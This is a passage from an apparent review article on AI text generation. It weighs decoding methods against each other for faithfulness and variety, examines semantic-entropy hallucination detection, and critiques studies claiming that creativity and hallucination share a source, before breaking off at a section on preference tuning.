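The model computes similarity from its internal representations of the tokens and uses the closest match. Chen, Wu and colleagues considered the top four tokens at each step and set both α and β to 0.3. The table shows their results for news summaries by OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta.

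| Method | Diversity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 83.57 | 42.46 |
| Contrastive search (α = 0.6) | 94.21 | 40.75 |
| Fidelity-enriched contrastive search | 93.18 | 52.01 |

Giving up variety was a poor way to make these summaries more faithful. Reducing the repetition penalty to zero, which gives greedy decoding, lowered diversity by more than ten points and raised faithfulness by less than two. The new method raised faithfulness by more than 11 points over contrastive search and lowered diversity by about one.

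But "diversity" here means only that a text doesn't repeat itself. If *r*₂, *r*₃ and *r*₄ are the shares of two-, three- and four-token sequences that are repeats, then:

diversity = 100 × (1 − *r*₂)(1 − *r*₃)(1 − *r*₄)

A summary in which 2% of the sequences of each length were repeats would score about 94. The method always makes the same choices, so ten requests to summarize the same text would produce ten identical summaries. The experiment shows that a summary can avoid repetition and still be faithful, which is narrower than the word "diversity" suggests.

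One example from the study shows how avoiding repetition can cause an unsupported addition. An article described a young footballer's trial with West Ham. Contrastive search wrote that he had impressed "on trial at Upton Park," which was West Ham's stadium at the time, but the article didn't say where the trial took place. Chen, Wu and colleagues suggest that the penalty on words already used had discouraged the model from repeating "West Ham." The reward for resembling the source brought "West Ham" back.

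### Newer methods and larger models

Yang, Si and Lin (2025), in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, noticed that models given a source often copy it stiffly. Their method, CoDe, scores each possible next token twice, once with the source in view and once without it, then combines the scores:

combined score = α × score with the source + (1 − α) × score without the source

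The weight α changes from token to token. It rises when the two sets of probabilities differ, or when the model is more confident with the source than without it. For the council's vote count, the model could only guess without the source, so the source would mostly determine the output. For an ordinary connecting phrase, the two sets of probabilities would probably be similar, and the model could write more as it does in free conversation. CoDe then favors candidates that closely match the source.

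Yang and colleagues tested this mainly on conversations in which the model had to use a supplied passage. With Llama 2 7B, greedy decoding scored 31.4 for variety of wording, and a judge model rated 86.9% of its responses faithful. Top-*k* sampling raised variety to 36.2 but lowered faithfulness to 75.3%. CoDe scored 35.6 for variety and 90.8% for faithfulness. On a summarization test that measured only faithfulness, it scored slightly higher than greedy decoding, 58.8 to 56.3. Like greedy decoding, CoDe makes no random choices, so it can vary its wording from one conversation to another but can't offer several versions of the same reply.

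Their results for three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba, are more informative about sampling itself. Each cell gives the score for greedy decoding, then for top-*k* sampling.

| Model size | Variety of wording | Responses judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 37.7 → 40.0 | 90.5% → 85.4% |
| 7 billion | 36.8 → 37.3 | 91.2% → 88.7% |
| 14 billion | 37.8 → 38.5 | 91.9% → 91.6% |

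Sampling lowered the smallest model's faithfulness by about five points and barely changed the largest model's. Larger models may assign higher probability to the words that the source determines, as in the 99.5% example. But sampling also added less variety to the larger models' output, which could explain part of the difference.

*Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) also adjusts scores during writing, adding a bonus to tokens that the source supports. In tests on summarization and question answering, this improved models' use of the source without retraining. The method needs the model's internal scores, which companies that offer models only through an online service often don't provide.

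Most users can change only the temperature, if anything, and within the usual range this has little effect on many models. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed most models' scores by no more than 0.02. These scores measured how close the output stayed to the supplied context or the correct answer. The exception was Falcon-7B, an older and smaller model, whose score fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset.

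Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Some questions asked about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer was invented. In 53% of 90 test conditions, models invented the fewest answers at a temperature above 0. Roig, who works for the software company Kamiwaza AI, concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models.

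That conclusion doesn't follow, because the comparison sets temperature zero against three higher settings. If temperature had no effect, zero would be best in about 25% of conditions by chance, but it was best in 47%. It is clearer that the effect is small. With documents of about 32,000 tokens, a typical model's overall accuracy differed by only about two percentage points between its best and worst temperatures, while the best and worst models differed by more than 70. At temperature zero, models were also much more likely to get stuck repeating themselves on long documents.

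A low temperature doesn't make model summaries as faithful as those written by people, either. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues compared the two, and in their main results, which used greedy decoding, the human summaries were more faithful. This was still true when the researchers raised the temperature to 0.3 and 0.7. Randomness can add errors, but without it a model still invents details when those are its most likely output.

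### Choosing the differences before writing

Another way to get variety is to make the random choices about ideas, before the model writes anything. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, do this in four steps:

1. The model lists the decisions that will shape its answer, such as the setting and narrator of a story.
2. For the first decision, it lists several suitable options, and an ordinary random number generator picks one.
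3. It does the same for each later decision, taking the earlier choices into account.
4. It writes an answer that fits all the choices.

The random number generator matters because models are bad at choosing randomly. When the model picked from its own list instead, variety in one test fell by about half. The method works even with greedy decoding, so it doesn't depend on randomness in the model's wording. That also makes it useful with recent models, whose training often leaves them with a narrow range of likely words.

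Geng and colleagues measured variety only among answers that met a quality threshold. On creative writing, an open model from OpenAI scored 5.25 with ordinary sampling and 9.44 with their method. When they raised the temperature to 5 and sampled from the model's top 20 tokens, the score fell to 0.03 because hardly any of the stories met the threshold.

They didn't test whether the method keeps text faithful to a source, but it could suit grounded generation. A model summarizing the library vote could list choices the source leaves open, such as whether to begin with the decision or the count, and whether to sound formal or conversational. It could then write each version at a low temperature. The list would have to exclude facts missing from the source. If it included "which city is the library in?", the random number generator would choose between Springfield and Dayton, and the final text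 would state the result as fact.

### Copying and effective faithfulness

More abstractive summaries, which depart further from the source's wording, also tend to be less faithful, because rewording gives the writer more chances to change the meaning. Abstractiveness is different from variety between outputs, since a model could write the same highly abstractive summary every time, or ten summaries that each copy a different sentence.

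This makes it easy to mistake copying for progress. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, argued that researchers should compare a new system with one that copies equally much. They call the difference effective faithfulness:

effective faithfulness = system's faithfulness − faithfulness of a control that copies equally much

To build the controls, they divided a set of news articles and headlines into four groups, according to how many of each headline's words came from the article. They trained a separate BART model on each group, without doing anything else to improve faithfulness. Three people then judged each of 200 headlines per model.

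| Control | Words copied from the article | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Least copying | 50.25% | 71.83% |
| Second group | 60.57% | 79.50% |
| Third group | 73.64% | 86.67% |
| Most copying | 86.94% | 89.17% |

Loss Truncation, one of the systems tested, is a training method that drops the examples that are hardest for a model to predict, since these often contain unsupported content. It scored 87.17%, compared with 83.33% for a standard BART model trained on all the data, an apparent gain of almost four points.

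But Loss Truncation copied 79.55% of its words, which places it between the third and fourth controls. It is 5.91 points above the third, out of a gap of 13.30, or about 44% of the way. A control that copied equally much should therefore score about 44% of the way from 86.67 to 89.17:

86.67 + 0.44 × (89.17 − 86.67) ≈ 87.8

Loss Truncation's 87.17 is slightly below this, so the apparent gain disappears. The same calculation for other systems gives these results.

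| System | Words copied | Faithfulness | Estimated control | Effective faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard BART | 76.12% | 83.33% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.55% | 87.17% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| Training only on words judged factual | 78.23% | 86.33% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.58% | 84.17% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

The figures from Ladhak and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that such methods improved mainly because they copied more. Going from 76.12% to 79.55% copying raises the control's estimated score by less than one point, so extra copying explains little of Loss Truncation's gain over standard BART. Standard BART had scored well below the controls, and most of the gain came from catching up with them. Loss Truncation still did no better than ordinary training on headlines with a similar amount of copying, and the 0.6-point difference between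 them is too small to mean much with 200 headlines.

The selector in the last row used variety to improve faithfulness. For each article, it picked the least copied of the four controls' outputs that a trained classifier labeled faithful. Its outputs were slightly more faithful than standard BART's and copied much less. In a related test on how-to articles, one source advised people with diarrhea to drink water and products such as Gatorade. Standard BART wrote "Drink plenty of water to stay hydrated," while the selector chose a version with "fluids," a word that wasn't in the source but arguably covers the advice better.

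When human judgments replaced the classifier in choosing among the four headlines, faithfulness reached 98% with only 63.55% of words copied. Nearly every article had at least one faithful headline among its four. Producing several versions and discarding the unfaithful ones can therefore be safer than relying on one cautious version, if there is a way to identify the unfaithful ones.

The same caution about copying applies to fidelity-enriched contrastive search, which explicitly rewards resemblance to the source. Its 11-point gain had no control for copying, so copying may explain part of it.

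### What ten samples can reveal

Variety can also help to find errors. If a model has learned the answer to a question, it should keep giving that answer even when the wording changes, but otherwise its answers may differ in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues use semantic entropy, which measures this variation in meaning, to detect arbitrary errors.

To compute it, a program puts two answers in the same group if an entailment classifier finds that each implies the other. If *p*(*C*ⱼ) is the share of answers in group *C*ⱼ, then:

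semantic entropy = −Σⱼ *p*(*C*ⱼ) ln *p*(*C*ⱼ)

Suppose someone asks a model ten times how the council voted. It might answer "seven to four," "7–4," "by seven votes to four" and so on, with the same meaning each time. All ten answers then fall into one group with a share of 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is 0.

Now suppose eight answers give 7 to 4, one gives 7 to 5 and one gives 6 to 5:

−(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.18 + 0.23 + 0.23 = 0.64

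The entropy is in nats because it is calculated with natural logarithms. Some papers use base 2 instead, which gives about 0.92 bits for the same answers. If all ten answers disagreed with one another, the entropy would be ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

Low entropy doesn't mean an answer is right. Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when they asked for a random city. A model with a similar bias could place every library in Springfield, and its answers would have an entropy of 0.

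*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports tests at five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. Higher temperatures generally split the answers into more groups but didn't consistently make hallucinations easier to detect, because some of the new variation had nothing to do with hallucination.

### Training for varied wording and constant meaning

Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, tried to make repeated errors easier to catch by changing the model itself. In a pilot study, Llama 3 8B gave exactly the same wrong answer ten times for about 12% of its hallucinations on one dataset. The researchers trained models to express an answer in many ways, hoping that when a model was unsure, the meaning of its answers would vary too.

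For each training question, a model rewrote the correct answer several times, given its earlier versions and using a higher temperature each time. A check discarded the whole set if any version changed the meaning. The researchers used the remaining sets for ordinary training on every version of the answer, and for a form of preference tuning that trained the model to favor a list of varied answers over a list of near-identical ones.

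With the entropy threshold set so that 80% of correct answers passed, 33.7% of hallucinations on NQ-Open, a set of real search questions, also passed before the ordinary training, and 19.0% passed after it. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the share fell from 30.3% to 22.4%. Entropy also rose for correct answers, but it rose more for wrong ones, so the two became easier to separate.

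The training didn't increase the models' factual knowledge. Llama's accuracy on a trivia dataset fell from 69.3% to 60.8% after training on varied answers. Training on single answers instead lowered it to 55.5%, so variety probably didn't cause the drop. Preference tuning alone kept accuracy at 69.5% and improved detection. The gains in detection were uneven, and in some tests training on single answers improved it more than training on varied ones did.

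This work is some of the clearest evidence that wording can become more diverse without claims becoming more diverse. The models learned to vary their wording, and their meaning varied most where they had been wrong. But Li and colleagues tested short answers to factual questions, which usually have one right answer. Some NQ-Open questions did have several correct answers, and the method put these in separate groups and treated the variety as a sign of error.

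### When samples disagree about what to mention

Summaries and captions have this problem far more often, because a faithful writer can choose what to include. Suppose five summaries of the council sentence read "The council voted 7 to 4 to close the library" and five read "The council voted on Tuesday to close the library." All ten are faithful, but neither version implies the other, so the entailment classifier puts them in two groups. The entropy is ln 2, or 0.69, which is higher than when two of the ten answers gave a wrong count.

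| Ten outputs | Sizes of groups | Entropy | Unfaithful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give the 7–4 count, in different words | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Eight give 7–4, one gives 7–5, one gives 6–5 | 8, 1, 1 | 0.64 | 2 |
| Five give the count and five give the day | 5, 5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| All say only that the library is in Springfield | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Captions of one image can vary in the same way. One might mention the blue coat of the woman at the bus stop, and another the empty road.

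A program can separate choices like these from wrong answers by comparing claims instead of whole outputs. It would check each summary for the vote count and the day of the vote, leaving out of each comparison any summary that doesn't include that detail. The five that give the count all give 7 to 4, and the five that give the day all give Tuesday, so the entropy is 0 for both. The wrong counts in the second row would still produce an entropy above 0.

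Springfield would still pass, because all the summaries that name a city agree. Only a check against the source can catch the error. Such a check could also keep a correct detail that only one summary in ten mentions, such as the street name, which a program that checks only for agreement might discard.

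## Do creativity and hallucination come from the same tendency?

Sampling at a high temperature can make a summary livelier, but it can also introduce a wrong number, so a model's good ideas and its errors may have the same origin. Some researchers think that removing the errors will also remove some of the ideas. Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective*, suggested that hallucinations may be useful because they foster creativity. *Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that rigidly minimizing departures from established fact suppresses the exploration that innovation needs. If so, a model trained never to guess that the Elm Street library is in Springfield might also stop writing headlines like "Elm Street library loses, 7–4."

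Creativity and hallucination share an origin in the sense that a language model writes true sentences, false sentences and metaphors by the same procedure, one token at a time. This doesn't show whether more imaginative models make more unsupported claims, or whether a method that reduces such claims also makes the writing duller.

The word "hallucination" adds to the confusion. Sui and colleagues and *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) both cite "hallucinated" proteins as a sign of hallucination's value. A neural network proposed these structures, and some proved stable when scientists tested them. But a proposed protein is a design to test, not a claim about a source, so it is more like a licensed addition than a wrong vote count.

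### Are hallucinations more like stories?

The best-known evidence for a link comes from Sui and colleagues, who found that hallucinated text tends to read more like a story. They trained a classifier on Reddit posts that experts had labeled as stories or not, then used its estimated probability that a text is a story to score how narrative the replies were in three collections of conversations.

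| Collection | Who wrote the hallucinated replies | Hallucinated | Partly hallucinated | Not hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.606 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older models | 0.658 | 0.612 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | – | 0.638 |

Hallucinated replies had the highest average in all three collections. But people wrote the replies in FaithDial, so its result describes human conversation. In HaluEval, the only collection whose hallucinated replies all came from a chatbot, the gap is 0.017, or about a tenth of a standard deviation.

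Personal anecdotes might explain much of the larger gap in the human replies. Someone chatting about a band, with a Wikipedia passage as the source, might write, "I saw them in Leeds with my brother." This could easily be true, but it counts as a hallucination because the passage can't support it. It is also the kind of sentence a story classifier is meant to detect.

Sui and colleagues also found that replies that were more narrative tended to score higher for coherence on another classifier. Across more than 65,000 replies, the relationship was statistically significant but tiny (pseudo-R² of 0.004). They don't claim that narrative makes text coherent, and they acknowledge that they haven't yet tested whether readers benefit from it.

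### Correct answers as creativity

*Shakespearean Sparks* (2025) looks for a link between creativity and hallucination inside the model. A language model passes text through a series of layers before it produces a word, and researchers can extract a provisional answer from each layer. The study repeatedly samples responses to questions that have several correct answers. At each layer, it measures how often the responses are wrong and how varied the correct ones are. It calls this variety creativity, and reports a trade-off between creativity and hallucination.

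Suppose a model has to name a city in Ohio ten times, and its answers include Dayton, Cleveland, Toledo and a city in Indiana. By this definition the model is fairly creative, although it has only recalled facts. The trade-off resembles the effect of temperature, because drawing on less likely answers brings in more of the correct ones but also more wrong ones. The trade-off is little guide to metaphor or storytelling, because an invented answer in this test can only be an error.

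### A proof that new statements are usually false

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, build on a mathematical framework by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala. They define innovation as the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training data. They assume that everything in the training data is true and that true statements are rare among all possible ones. They also assume that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

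Let *g*(*U*) be the probability that the model produces an unseen statement, and *q* the probability that any given unseen statement is true. It follows that, on average:

hallucination rate = *g*(*U*) × (1 − *q*)

If 1,000 of a million unseen statements were true, *q* would be 0.001, and 99.9% of the model's new statements would be false. A model that only repeated its training data would neither hallucinate nor innovate. Das and Srivastava therefore call innovation and hallucination "two sides of the same coin." They also show that more training data can't by itself eliminate hallucination in a model that still innovates.

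This argument depends mainly on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which fails once the model has a source. Given the sentence about the council, "A majority voted for closure" is more likely to be true than "A majority voted against closure," even if neither sentence appeared in the model's training data. Nearly every sentence in a summary is absent from the training data, including plain paraphrases.

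The proof also treats the model as writing without a prompt. Das and Srivastava call this a significant simplification but expect their conclusions to hold, or even grow stronger, in more realistic settings. That is plausible when a model answers questions from memory, but it is hard to see how it could be true when the model writes from a short document it can read as it goes.

### Inventing something without believing it

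Oliver Bown of the University of New South Wales argues in *“Hallucinating” AIs Sound Creative, but Let’s Not Celebrate Being Wrong* that people manage to be creative without getting their facts wrong. He was responding to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had defended hallucinations by saying that GPT's strength is its creativity.

Bown describes creative work as a search in which people both generate and evaluate ideas. In brainstorming, people put off judgment so that they don't reject a promising idea too soon, but they judge the ideas later. A novelist can likewise invent a town without believing that it exists. Bown considered GPT-4 a powerful generator of ideas but thought that the user still had to do the final evaluation. Nobody evaluated the recipes that one supermarket's app suggested from the contents of a customer's basket, and one was for a drink that would have produced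 chlorine gas.

On this view, the same process may well generate both good ideas and errors, and checking the results separates them. The experiment by Ladhak and colleagues fits this well, since people could pick out a faithful headline from four drafts for nearly every article. Bown also noticed that a version of GPT that could run its own code and adjust to the results was already starting to do some of the checking itself.

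Many hallucinations seem to come from relying on what is usual, which is nearly the opposite of creativity. When a model wrongly reported the Safari icon in a Mac's Dock, or wrongly placed a footballer's trial at West Ham's stadium, it chose the most conventional detail available.

### How Whiteboard scores imagination and hallucination together

Studies usually score creativity and hallucination on different texts, which makes it hard to tell how the two are related. In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called Whiteboard to score both on the same response. They gave the same 80 prompts to 79 models from 18 providers, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and obtained 6,229 usable responses.

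Each prompt states what the model may invent. In one task, the model writes a story from a fact sheet and may add dialogue, small actions and sensory details, but not new facts about the world of the story. One sheet describes a marble floor with raised cracks and a character, Priya, who remembers left and right by touch. In one model's story, she uses the cracks as a map to find the way out. The idea is new, but it depends only on details from the sheet, so Whiteboard gave it a top score for imagination and found no unsupported detail.

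Another sheet has a character, Otto, who identifies coins by weight and must return a lost pouch to its owner. A model had him recognize the coins as the ones used at Sima's spice stall. Whiteboard flagged this as unsupported because weight can reveal a coin's denomination but not where people spend it.

The scoring works roughly as follows:

1. A program calculates an imagination score from signals suited to the task, such as how rare an idea is compared with a bank of common answers. No language model acts as judge.
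2. It multiplies this score by a support score between 0 and 1, which measures whether the response stayed within the limits of the prompt.
3. It scores the same response separately for several types of hallucination.
4. The researchers compare how the 79 models rank on each type of imagination and each type of hallucination.

The second step is what Tang and colleagues call a gate:

gated imagination = raw imagination × support

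They also analyzed the raw scores without the gate, and a third version that subtracts part of the hallucination score from the gated score. With seven types of imagination, nine types of hallucination and three versions of the scores, there were 189 correlations to test. Only 23 remained significant after correcting for the number of tests and controlling for general ability and overlap between the scoring formulas. Of these, 22 were negative, meaning that models with more of a given type of imagination had less of a given type of hallucination. The table shows some of the strongest correlations.

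| Type of imagination | Type of hallucination | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing an analogy between two systems | Stating a detail of the first system as a fact about the second | −0.81 |
| Forming a hypothesis from supplied evidence | Citing the wrong evidence | −0.69 |
| Writing a story from a fact sheet | Adding unsupported details | −0.66 |
| Working out the effects of one impossible premise | Adding further impossibilities | −0.61 |
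| Writing code with an unusual strategy | Using functions that don't exist | −0.60 |

The only positive correlation (0.27) was between analogies and unsupported detail. Tang and colleagues dismiss it as an artifact because it barely passed the threshold.

They also examined each of the 80 prompts separately. Scores varied enough to calculate a correlation across models for 55 prompts, and it was negative for all 55, with a median of −0.63. They conclude that imagination is an "antidote" to hallucination.

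### Does imagination really prevent hallucination?

Part of this result comes from how the gate affects the scores. Suppose three models are equally inventive but differ in how well they keep to the fact sheet.

| Invented model | Raw imagination | Support | Gated imagination | Unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 10% |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 30% |
| C | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 50% |

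Although the three models are equally inventive, their gated imagination falls as their unsupported content rises, with a perfect negative correlation. The gate is still a reasonable way to define creativity, which has to suit the task as well as be new. But it makes the claim that imaginative models hallucinate less partly true by definition.

A single score that combines novelty and fit can hide a tendency for one to fall as the other rises. When Yang, Yuan and colleagues gave six models a prompt that encouraged innovation, every model's answers scored higher for originality but lower for feasibility.

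Six of the 22 negative correlations came from the raw scores, so the gate can't explain all of them. But those six were less stable, and leaving out all the models from one provider could reduce them to only one. Tang and colleagues say that the raw scores alone can't support a conclusion.

They also controlled for any measurement that fed into both an imagination score and a hallucination score. The main correlations involved no such measurements, so the control did not affect them. But different measurements can still capture the same behavior. If one rises when a story stays with its fact sheet and another rises when the story departs from it, the two will move in opposite directions even if their formulas share nothing. Subtracting a hallucination score from an imagination score, as the third version does, can also make the two look opposed.

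A simpler explanation for the pattern is that some models are better than others at everything. A capable model might find more unusual ideas and make fewer mistakes, without either causing the other. When Tang and colleagues averaged across all types, the correlation was about −0.41, and it hardly changed when they controlled for response length or model release date. When they controlled for general capability, it shrank to −0.09.

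Tang and colleagues reply that their measure of capability is partly a measure of imagination, so controlling for it may remove some of the real relationship. For any model without an outside leaderboard score, they used the average of its other imagination scores. They add that all 22 specific correlations survived the same control. These points are fair, but they support a link between particular skills, such as drawing an analogy and knowing where it stops applying, much more strongly than they support a general protective effect.

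The results for individual prompts have the same problem, because they compare different models answering the same prompt. A more capable model could do better on both scores every time. Each model answered each prompt once, and the analysis doesn't show that any one model hallucinates less when it is more imaginative.

The models also differed very little overall. Differences between prompts accounted for 74.5% of the variation in imagination scores, and differences between models for only 0.41%. The test could distinguish 54 of the 1,653 pairs of models. Setting the temperature to 0 strengthened the overall correlation from −0.33 to −0.72 in the 43 models tested, perhaps because random variation blurred the ranking less.

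Whiteboard also uses the term "hallucination" broadly. One model wrote a sound program but put reasoning before it, although the prompt had asked for only a data object. Whiteboard classed this as a type of hallucination. Most people would call it a formatting error, and more capable models are likely to make fewer of those too.

### What the human raters saw

Two people rated 6,640 responses from 0 to 4 for both imagination and unsupported content. Their ratings agreed reasonably well with Whiteboard's scores (correlations of 0.72 for imagination and 0.69 for hallucination). But the correlation between their imagination and unsupported-content ratings, after averaging each by model, was only −0.14 (95% confidence interval −0.37 to +0.11).

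That interval includes zero, so the ratings don't confirm that imaginative models hallucinate less. They also don't fit well with a strong trade-off, which would have produced a clearly positive correlation. On these tasks, a model's imagination seems to be a poor predictor of its reliability.

The raters also judged whether the prompt permitted the unsupported content they found. They accepted between 18.7% and 22.8% of each type of hallucination. Tang and colleagues had asked whether some types, such as fabricated detail in fiction, are especially productive, but none stood out.

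Whiteboard's raters considered what each prompt allowed, so a true, helpful fact could still break the prompt's rules. This differs from asking whether readers would accept a benign addition to a summary. Still, the narrow range suggests that the type of an addition alone is a poor guide to whether it is acceptable.

### What happens when researchers reduce hallucination

Comparing models can't show how making one model more cautious would change it. In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) applied three methods designed to reduce hallucination and measured the effect on creativity. They expected all three to reduce creativity.

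They tested open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters on programming problems and short stories. Their main results concern divergent creativity, which means producing different or unusual ideas. The table gives the approximate range of changes across models, relative to the same models without the method.

| Method | How it works | Code | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | The model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises | −3% to +12.5%, mostly up | +2% to +8% |
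| DoLa | The program favors words whose probability grows between an earlier layer and the last one | −2.5% to +3%, mostly down | −8% to −2% |
| Retrieval | The program adds three related passages to the prompt | −5% to +3%, no clear trend | Not tested |

If creativity and hallucination rose and fell together, all three methods should have lowered creativity. Chain of Verification mostly raised it, perhaps because generating questions about a draft leads the model toward alternatives. Retrieval may have made little difference because the passages were a poor match for the programming problems, which were framed as little stories, while many of the passages came from tutorials and technical documentation.

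However, Banerjee and colleagues didn't report how much the models hallucinated before and after applying the three methods. The methods had reduced hallucination in earlier research, but this experiment doesn't show whether they did so here. It shows only how they affect creativity, which is half of the comparison in the paper's title.

Their measures of creativity are also narrow. For stories, they used the same measure of repetition that Chen, Wu and colleagues applied to summaries, so a story can score well even if the plot is a cliché. For code, it is the share of programming techniques in a solution that don't appear in a set of about 30 human solutions:

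divergent creativity = techniques absent from the human solutions / all techniques used

This formula rewards an unusual technique even if the program doesn't work. None of the three methods had much effect on a separate measure of whether solutions were correct and obeyed the constraints.

Banerjee and colleagues then investigated why DoLa reduced variety. They found that activity in the early layers predicted creative solutions better than activity in the later ones, and DoLa subtracts an earlier layer's predictions. When they strengthened the five layers most associated with creativity and weakened the five least associated with it, variety rose and correctness held steady in the models they reported. This suggests that DoLa reduces variety because of how it works, and that improving accuracy doesn't have to reduce variety.

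### When the two move together and when they don't

Yang, Yuan and colleagues asked six models, mostly from 2024, for short answers to 100 open-ended problems in ten scientific fields. Language models judged the answers, and people checked the classifications. An "intelligent hallucination" was an answer that scored high on originality and value and at least middling on feasibility. A "defective hallucination" contained factual errors, faulty logic or serious violations of scientific principles. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

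| Setting | Intelligent | Defective |
|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt, temperature 1 | 9.6% | 1.3% |
| Strict prompt, temperature 0.4 | 7.1% | 0.6% |
| Strict prompt with retrieval | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Relaxed prompt, temperature 1 | 18.6% | 0.5% |

Lowering the temperature or adding retrieved facts reduced both intelligent and defective answers, as the shared-origin theory predicts. But relaxing the prompt to encourage innovation nearly doubled the intelligent answers and more than halved the defective ones. Each change had the same direction of effect in every model tested. So creativity and error can look like one tendency or two, depending on what the researcher changes. Temperature affects every choice the model makes, while an instruction can target one kind of answer.

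The labels make the second result look stronger than it is. An answer can count as an intelligent hallucination without containing any false or unsupported statement, so a sound and original proposal would qualify. To count as a defective hallucination, an answer must also lack innovation or practical use. Making an answer more innovative can therefore move it out of the defective group without making it more accurate.

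Yang, Yuan and colleagues found that intelligent hallucinations made up less than half of the answers in 21 of 24 combinations of model and prompt. The share ranged from 1.7% for GPT-4o mini with retrieval to 71.1% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with the relaxed prompt. Someone hoping to benefit from a model's inventions therefore needs a good way to sort the intelligent ones from the rest.

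### From stories and ideas to summaries and captions

None of these experiments tested summaries or captions, and creativity means different things in different tasks. Someone who asks for a new use for the closed Elm Street library wants an idea that isn't in any source. A summary of the council's vote can be creative in its wording, order or emphasis without adding a new fact. A model could therefore face a trade-off when it proposes scientific hypotheses but not when it writes a headline.

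Whiteboard's stories from fact sheets come closest to grounded generation. Models that wrote more imaginatively within the sheet's limits tended to add fewer unsupported details, with or without the gate. But those limits are looser than a summary's. If the sheet described the council meeting, the model could add rain on the windows and a councillor tapping a pen, details that would be confabulation in a news summary.

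The prompts also stated the limits, which people asking for a summary rarely do. A model that respects a list of forbidden claims may still add the name of a city when nobody has told it not to. Good results on the stories are therefore some evidence that a model can follow a clear rule about additions, but not that it will apply the right rule unprompted.

Measures from code transfer even less well. An unusual programming technique can be correct, and running the program will show whether it works, whereas a vote count in a summary is wrong if it differs from the source. The tests of variety in stories are more relevant, because a summary can also avoid repetition, but they don't check whether the source supports the summary's claims.

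Captions add a further difficulty because the model may misread the picture. If it mistakes a bag beside the woman at the bus stop for a dog, the caption contains an invented animal, but the cause is a recognition error that making the model less imaginative would not fix. Fact-sheet stories and code prompts give the model its information as text, so we can't use them to measure how often this happens.

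Tasks that have a source provide more direct evidence. People rated the most metaphorical captions by Sahu and colleagues as about as well grounded as the most literal ones, although the rating scale was imprecise. CoDe, the method by Yang, Si and Lin, made replies more varied in wording and more faithful. These results show that lively wording doesn't have to come with invented facts, though they don't show that imagination makes a model more faithful. Whether training can improve liveliness and faithfulness at once is a separate question that depends on what the training rewards.

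## What does preference tuning do to faithfulness and variety?

Preference tuning rewards the kinds of output that raters chose when comparing pairs. A rater who picks one caption of the woman at the bus stop over another might like its accuracy, its length or its mood, but the training data usually record only the choice. If raters overlook or enjoy invented details, a model trained on their choices can learn to invent more. The training can also make a model's outputs more alike, because it shifts probability toward the kinds of output raters chose.

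### From a choice to a trained model

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example outputs. They keep a frozen copy of the result as a reference. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they next train a reward model to give each output *y* for a source *x* a score, *r*(*x*, *y*). For each comparison, with *y*⁺ as the output the rater preferred and *y*⁻ as the one the rater rejected, the training tries to minimize:

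reward-model loss = −ln σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻))

The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers one output over another depends only on the difference between their scores.

The main model then writes outputs of its own, and training adjusts it to raise the average of:

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β ln(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*))

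Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to an output, and π₀ is the probability that the reference model gives it. The second term penalizes moving away from the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, needs no separate reward model. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, give its loss, again averaged over all comparisons, as:

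DPO loss = −ln σ(β ln(π(*y*⁺ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)) − β ln(π(*y*⁻ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)))

When training starts, the model and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred caption and halves that of the rejected one, the number inside σ becomes 0.1 × (ln 2 + ln 2), or about 0.139, and the loss falls to 0.626.

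The loss would fall just as much if the preferred caption contained an invented detail. Neither loss checks the output against the source, so these methods can teach faithfulness only if the preference data favors faithful outputs.

### What raters reward

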